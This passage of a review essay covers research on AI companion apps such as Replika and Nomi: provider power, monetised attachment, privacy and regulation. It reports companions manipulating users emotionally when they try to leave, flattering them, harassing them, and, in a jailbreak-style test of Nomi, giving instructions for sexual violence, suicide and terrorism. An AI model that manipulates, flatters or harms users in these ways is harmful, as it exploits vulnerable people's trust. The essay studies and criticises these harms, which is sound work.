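In Lange's view, providers do wrong when they combine this power with a design that encourages users to expect commitment. The power alone isn't wrong, since novelists have it over their characters. Lange compares the provider to a financial advice firm that uses scripts to win clients' trust. Such a firm takes on obligations even if it never promised anything, and a disclaimer in the contract doesn't cancel them. So building companions this way is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning there is a serious moral reason against it that other reasons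 could outweigh.

The argument is weakest for users who know all this. The heavy users whom Manoli and colleagues studied denied that their chatbots had real human qualities, and an adult can knowingly enter a relationship that may not last. Lange replies that memory, warmth and personal attention produce the expectations anyway, and that providers design these features to do so. Lange seems right about how people feel, but it is less clear that a company wrongs someone who saw the risk and accepted it.

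The argument also doesn't settle whether Luka was right to filter Replika, because it is a criticism of the design, not of any particular update. Luka couldn't solve the problem by giving up its power, either. If nobody could alter a companion, its user would be safe from unwanted updates, but nobody could repair it if it harassed them. Lange therefore looks for outside constraints that partly make up for the missing accountability.

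### Attachment as income

Such power would be less worrying if the provider put its users' interests first. The Utility-Ethicality Dilemma arises because users' attachment brings in revenue, so a company may earn more from a user who can't leave than from one who has recovered.

Muldoon and Parke call their version of this the "engagement–wellbeing paradox", in which developers can profit from prolonging the loneliness they claim to solve. They accept that a service people value can benefit both users and developers up to a point, but argue that the two groups' interests conflict when deeper attachment keeps customers while harming their wellbeing.

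Muldoon and Parke describe companion apps that use affection to sell. Some users received locked voice messages that they had to pay to hear, with a note saying that it felt "a bit intimate" to send one for the first time. Muldoon and Parke also reproduce Replika advertisements from 2022 and 2025 and say that Luka explicitly targeted lonely men and people who had experienced childhood trauma. Two advertisements can show that Luka used this approach, but not how much of its marketing did. Lange cites a 2025 study in which De Freitas and colleagues documented emotional manipulation at the moment of leaving.

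Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) compiled the largest collection of bad behaviour by Replika in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*. They found harmful behaviour by the AI in 10,371 (29.3%) of the 35,390 posts and conversation excerpts they gathered, which 10,149 users had shared on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. The behaviour fell into six categories: relational transgression, harassment, verbal abuse, self-harm, misinformation and privacy violations.

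Users chose which conversations to share, so the 29.3% figure does not show how often conversations with Replika were harmful. A harmful reply also does not show that the company put profit first, because a companion that insults its user is probably bad for business. The likelier cause is a poorly controlled model. The paid voice messages are better evidence of the dilemma, because their emotional appeal leads directly to a payment.

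Privacy creates a similar conflict. A companion has to remember what users tell it in order to seem caring, and those memories amount to a file on them. Piispanen, Myllyviita and colleagues (2024), in *Smoke Screens and Scapegoats*, read Replika's privacy policy closely and compared it with press reports. Luka collected every message, photo, video and voice recording, and details such as birth date, pronouns and work status. It also gathered technical data, including an advertising identifier and the websites people had visited before Luka's.

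On 28 March, one of the researchers then asked Luka for a copy of his data. Luka passed the request to the relevant department on 2 April, but by 10 August he had received nothing. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally gives a company one month to respond, or three in complicated cases. This was a single request, but it tested whether Luka did what its policy promised.

Other companion apps may be no better. Muldoon and Parke cite a Mozilla Foundation review of 11 romantic chatbots, which found that over 90% sold user data to third parties. This group-wide figure doesn't show whether Luka did so, and Luka denied using conversations for advertising.

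### Subscriptions or advertising?

Most companion services earn their revenue mainly from subscriptions, according to Muldoon and Parke, and this is arguably the safer model. An advertising business earns more the longer people use it, while a subscription business collects the same fee regardless and spends more on computing when chats run long. A subscription business also has less need to build profiles for advertisers.

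The investment firm Ark Invest, which Muldoon and Parke cite, estimated that companion apps earn about US$0.03 per hour of use from subscriptions and that advertising in the style of social media could raise this to US$0.15. At that higher rate, a user who went from one hour a day to three would bring in about US$164 a year instead of US$55. Under the US$70 yearly subscription that Replika charged in early 2023, the added hours would bring in no extra revenue.

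But Luka needs users to renew their subscriptions. It loses US$70 a year if a Replika user makes friends and cancels, and keeps that income if a user is miserable but can't bear to say goodbye. Gyms and newspapers also lose money when people cancel, but a dissatisfied gym member can join another gym without grieving for the old one. The threat of cancellation normally gives a subscription business a reason to treat its customers well, but that threat is weakest among the most attached users.

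Luka's incentives also depend on what the subscription buys. Replika charged for romance, which gave Luka a reason to let the free companion flirt. An app funded by advertising earns more when users spend longer on it, while one that charges for intimacy earns more when users become deeply attached, and that incentive may be worse for a lonely person.

A company that relies on subscriptions can also switch to advertising later. Muldoon and Parke compare today's companion apps to Google and Facebook before they turned to advertising, and note that Character.AI did not rule it out when pitching to investors in 2023. By the time a company switched, it would already have years of intimate conversations to use. Subscriptions align the maker's interests with those of users who are content and free to leave, and on balance they are better than advertising, but they offer little protection to people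 who would be better off without the app.

### When the protector is also the seller

The two tensions make each other worse. Users rely on the provider to set limits, but those limits affect the provider's income. When Luka restored erotic roleplay only for earlier users, it may have wanted to do right by people it had hurt or to keep them as subscribers, and either motive would have led to the same decision. Luka had less financial reason to respond to people harassed by the free version, since they had no subscription to cancel.

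Users can't easily find out which motive the company has, so even an honest safety measure looks suspicious to them. In *Technically Love*, people whose companions became terse or shallow often blamed a model update or heavier censorship without knowing which it was. Replika users in particular complained that they could not reach the company.

Data protection law settles only part of this. The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, to explain what it does with the data and to give people a copy on request. The Garante used these rules to make Luka check ages. Piispanen and colleagues show that a policy can appear to comply even when users can't get their own records. Lange also cites Parke, who argued in 2025 that existing regulations lack provisions for data that companies extract by simulating intimacy.

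Even if Luka complied fully with the GDPR, a user might leave with a complete chat log but lose the companion, because the regulation does not oblige Luka to keep running the model behind it. Age checks keep children out but do not establish what a provider owes its adult users.

Lai proposes that companies plan for retiring a model by providing archives, optional access to old versions and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. These would have helped many of the people who lost a companion in 2023 or 2025. But someone would still have to decide which old versions are too harmful to keep. If OpenAI had waited a few months to withdraw the flattering update of April 2025, some users would probably have asked to keep it too.

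## What did the authors do next, and how was the paper received?

Ciriello, Hannon, Chen and Vaast returned to loneliness in their next study of companions, with Zara Rubinsztein. In *A.I., All Too Human A.I.*, a paper for the 2025 European Conference on Information Systems, they examined the Companionship-Alienation Irony using 18 interviews, 93 surveys and 166 social media posts. They studied Replika and other companions, such as Character.AI and Pi.AI. The surveys were new material, and their number matches the 93 social media posts in the 2024 paper only by coincidence.

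Half of the users saw the AI as a friend, 31% as a sexual partner and 19% as a counsellor. The shares add up to 100%, so the researchers seem to have put each user in a single group, although the same person can flirt with a companion and ask it for advice. The share who saw a sexual partner looks high beside the small share of sexual posts that *Me and My Bot* found on Reddit, but someone can think of a companion as a sexual partner and still post mostly about their day. The follow-up is too small to show how common each kind of bond is among millions of users.

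The interviews are its main improvement on the 2024 paper, because an interviewer can ask when someone began to spend their evenings with a companion, whether they were already lonely, and who they used to see. Interviews can also reach people who would never post about their companion for fear of ridicule. But they still rely on memory, and a person who is attached to a companion may be a poor judge of whether they have lost friends because of it. The randomised French experiment is much better evidence on cause and effect.

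Ciriello and colleagues found that users moved back and forth between connection and alienation. Users knew they were confiding in something non-human, but struggled with what the researchers call a "suppressed awareness" of this. The word "suppressed" may go too far. People cry at films without suppressing the knowledge that the actors are fine, and the heavy users Manoli and colleagues studied were quite open about knowing the AI wasn't human.

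The title plays on Nietzsche's *Human, All Too Human*, and the researchers describe the bond as a "Nietzschean existential irony". They argue that people crave imitated empathy because they are struggling to find meaning in a meaningless world. This would explain why the researchers call the irony irreconcilable, since changing the app would not change the human condition. But the same explanation would fit pets, novels and religion about as well, and it is hard to think of an interview answer that would count against it. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest a more ordinary explanation, that the apps appeal to people because they feel heard.

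The researchers also call for design and regulation that strengthen human relationships rather than replace them. They want regulators to act before AI companions repeat and amplify the harms of social media.

### Sexbots and Schopenhauer

Rubinsztein and Ciriello had already applied dialectical inquiry to sexbots in 2024, using the word for AI-enabled sexual technologies in general. They took a "compassionate imperative" from Schopenhauer, who thought that compassion was the basis of morality, and asked whether sexbots would make people more compassionate or more cruel. The paper describes work in progress, so its finding that sexbots could do either is preliminary.

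Ciriello's *Artificial companionship* (2025), an article in *AI & Society*, also seems to draw on Schopenhauer. Its subtitle refers to his hedgehog's dilemma, a parable in which animals huddle together for warmth but prick each other with their spines. The parable suits the subject because a companion app is meant to offer closeness without the risk of being hurt.

### From tensions to fines and bans

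Ciriello has been much blunter in the press. In the October 2024 article *The AI sexbot industry is just getting started*, Ciriello (2024) compared sexbot use to gambling, as a behaviour where the problem lies more with providers than with users. Ciriello did not excuse users, and wrote that there is "something vicious" about replacing a human being with a totally submissive machine, but argued that going after users probably isn't the best approach and that governments should hold providers accountable.

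One reason is that a provider can change or shut down millions of AI partners at any moment. Ciriello says that over half a million people had subscribed to Replika before the change that users called "The Lobotomy".

The gambling comparison is useful because it fits a product that some people enjoy without harm, but whose seller should look out for the others. It works less well in practice because a casino can see how much a customer has lost, but Luka can't easily see whether a subscriber has stopped meeting friends.

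The article is also less careful than the academic work. It says that Replika disabled erotic roleplay for fear of a regulatory backlash, although Kuyda gave a different reason. It says that companion systems read what users write to tailor advertisements, which Luka denied doing.

A week later, in *Humanising AI could lead us to dehumanise ourselves*, Ciriello and Chen (2024) proposed that governments outlaw exaggerated claims of "genuine empathy", fine companies that make them, and shut down repeat offenders. Such a rule might well apply to Replika's old promise that it "genuinely cares about you". But Luka could delete that sentence and go on selling a chatbot that writes caring messages, so the rule would reduce personification in the marketing but not in the product.

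In April 2025, Ciriello published *AI companion chatbots incite sexual violence, self-harm, terrorism*, which describes a test of Nomi, a companion app from the start-up Glimpse AI that advertises "unfiltered chats". Ciriello tested the app after a tip-off from a member of the public, and got past its age check with a false birth date and a disposable email address. In a conversation of less than 90 minutes, the chatbot gave detailed instructions for sexual violence, suicide and terrorism.

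Glimpse AI called the test a bad-faith attempt to jailbreak Nomi, meaning trick it into ignoring its limits, and said anyone can do this to a major language model. It added that Nomi was for adults only and that several users had credited it with saving their lives. The Conversation, which published the article, had given the company a detailed summary of the exchange but not the full transcript, so Glimpse AI could not check how hard Ciriello had pushed the chatbot.

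The test is good evidence that Nomi's safeguards were weak, but one deliberate test can't show how often ordinary users get such replies. "Adults only" is a poor defence for an app that Google's store rated as suitable from the age of 12. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also lists the case in its database of AI incidents, but the entry, *AI Chatbot Nomi Sparks Harmful Incitement* (2025), summarises what others had reported.

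Nomi and Replika show opposite sides of the Autonomy-Control Paradox. Luka hurt Replika's users by filtering their companions. Glimpse AI refused to filter Nomi, citing free expression, which left users with little protection from what the chatbot might tell them in a crisis.

Ciriello asked lawmakers to consider banning AI companions that foster emotional connections without essential safeguards, such as detecting a mental health crisis and directing the user to professional help. He said regulators should heavily fine providers whose chatbots incite crimes, and shut down those that reoffend. He also said parents and teachers should talk to children about the apps. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, had promised this kind of enforcement but had not yet acted against any AI companion.

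Ciriello has also advised eSafety, according to a profile by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. The profile lists more than 100 media commentaries and a 2026 book, *Compassionate Digital Innovation*. The 2024 paper's ideas may therefore have reached more people through journalism than through the paper itself.

### A fourth tension

Among researchers, Knox and colleagues have made the fullest use of the paper. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, they borrow the Replika study's definition of companionship and summarise all three of its tensions. They then add a "complementary" one: features that make companionship possible can also cause harm, so removing the harm may remove some of the companionship too.

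A companion that tells its user it gets lonely when they log off will seem more like a friend, but the user may feel guilty about leaving. Knox and colleagues recommend that companions avoid expressing vulnerability, fear or suffering unless the benefit outweighs the harm, and instead offer reassurance such as "I don't experience distress when offline". This tension is separate from the Utility-Ethicality Dilemma, because a charity with no need for revenue would face it too.

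They also distinguish between two kinds of wish, which helps with the Autonomy-Control Paradox, although they don't present the distinction as a solution. Someone may want a cigarette now and also want to stop smoking, and a product can serve either wish. A companion that does whatever its user asks serves the first kind. A user who wants constant agreement tonight may also want to keep their friends, and a limit on flattery would then protect something they care about. But Luka would have to know which users have that second wish, and it has a financial interest in the answer.

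Their definition of harm leads to a disagreement with the 2025 follow-up. Knox and colleagues compare a user's life with what it would be without the companion, and with what it would be with a more responsibly designed one. By the second standard, an app could make a person less lonely overall and still harm them, if a better app would have given the same comfort without discouraging them from seeing friends. This assumes that a better app is possible, which Ciriello and colleagues seem to doubt when they call the irony irreconcilable. Researchers could test this by comparing two designs over several months.

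### Should anyone build companions?

Knox and colleagues list the 2024 paper among works that question whether anyone should develop AI companions at all. The list also includes work by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the sociologist Sherry Turkle.

The abstract of *Ethical Tensions in Human-AI Companionship* gives a milder impression. It questions the personification of AI, which a company could reduce without closing its app, and offers "practical guidance" for navigating the tensions in a future where such relationships may be common. The two readings are compatible, since researchers can question whether a product should exist and still advise people on living with it. But Ciriello's later journalism fits the milder one better. In the Nomi article, Ciriello proposes a ban only for companions without safeguards, and writes that with enforceable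 standards companions "can enrich our lives".

Ekandjo cites the paper, along with Kefi and colleagues, as calling for comprehensive regulation that prioritises transparency, protects privacy and prevents misuse. Ciriello and Chen later asked for similar measures in public, but also wanted fines and shutdowns.

### What Ekandjo took from it

Ekandjo relies on the paper most when describing how companions are governed, and treats the Autonomy-Control Paradox and the Utility-Ethicality Dilemma as the central tensions there. The Companionship-Alienation Irony does not have this role. Ekandjo calls the social effects of companions paradoxical, because they may encourage people to socialise or distract them from it, but cites other studies for this. Two of those, by Skjuve and colleagues and by Siemon and colleagues, came out before 2024, so the Companionship-Alienation Irony did not describe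 a new tension. The paper's more distinctive contribution is probably its attention to the provider.

Ekandjo's main criticism of the 13 studies in the review, including the 2024 paper, is that they don't adequately explain how emotional intimacy becomes market value or how commercial incentives change the ethics of care. The 2024 paper describes a Utility-Ethicality Dilemma but doesn't explain how a company turns a user's affection into income, or at what point doing so becomes exploitation.

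Muldoon and Parke, whose work was not among the 13 studies, partly fill this gap with their engagement–wellbeing paradox. They also borrow the theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", in which people cling to something that stands in the way of the good life they hope it will bring. A full explanation would also need data, for example on whether users renew more often as they become more attached. Luka presumably has such data but has little reason to publish it.

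Ekandjo also asks for research on how these relationships end, often abruptly because of a company's decision, and on business models that could balance profit with users' wellbeing. Both requests follow from what happened to Replika users in 2023.

### Passing citations and a partial test

Other papers rely less on the study. Lai's work on the GPT-4o protests cites it for the comparison of losing erotic roleplay to a companion's death. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, cite it once, alongside two other works, for the point that unhealthy dependence can lead to unrealistic expectations and damage relationships. They drew their list of 14 signs of emotional overreliance from other sources.

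Knox and colleagues, Ekandjo, and Nguyen and colleagues neither test the three tensions as a set nor argue against them, but Nguyen and colleagues have evidence that bears on the first. After excluding pure roleplay, they analysed 114 Character.AI and Replika conversations donated by 110 adults. At least one sign of overreliance appeared in 72 of the conversations (63.2%), while harm arising from the relationship was visible in only 12 (10.5%).

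Users rarely voiced either half of the irony. In four conversations the user indicated that the AI made them feel less alone, and in five that it reduced their need for other people. One user was sad to be confiding in an AI because there seemed to be nobody else, and another had not realised how lonely they were until the chats became a comfort. People have little reason to tell a chatbot that they turned down a dinner invitation, so these low counts don't refute the irony, and reading transcripts probably won't settle the matter.

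Nguyen and colleagues suggest that companies could use software to watch for repeated signs of overreliance and respond gently, for instance by asking users for their own judgement before offering advice. In their tests, language models detected 12 of the 14 signs satisfactorily, although the signs were much more common in the tests than in real chats. Such monitoring could give Luka some of the warning that a casino gets from a customer's losses. But to protect users this way, the company would have to analyse their intimate conversations over long periods, which would give it still more power over the relationship. The researchers warn that it could reuse what it learned to keep people engaged.
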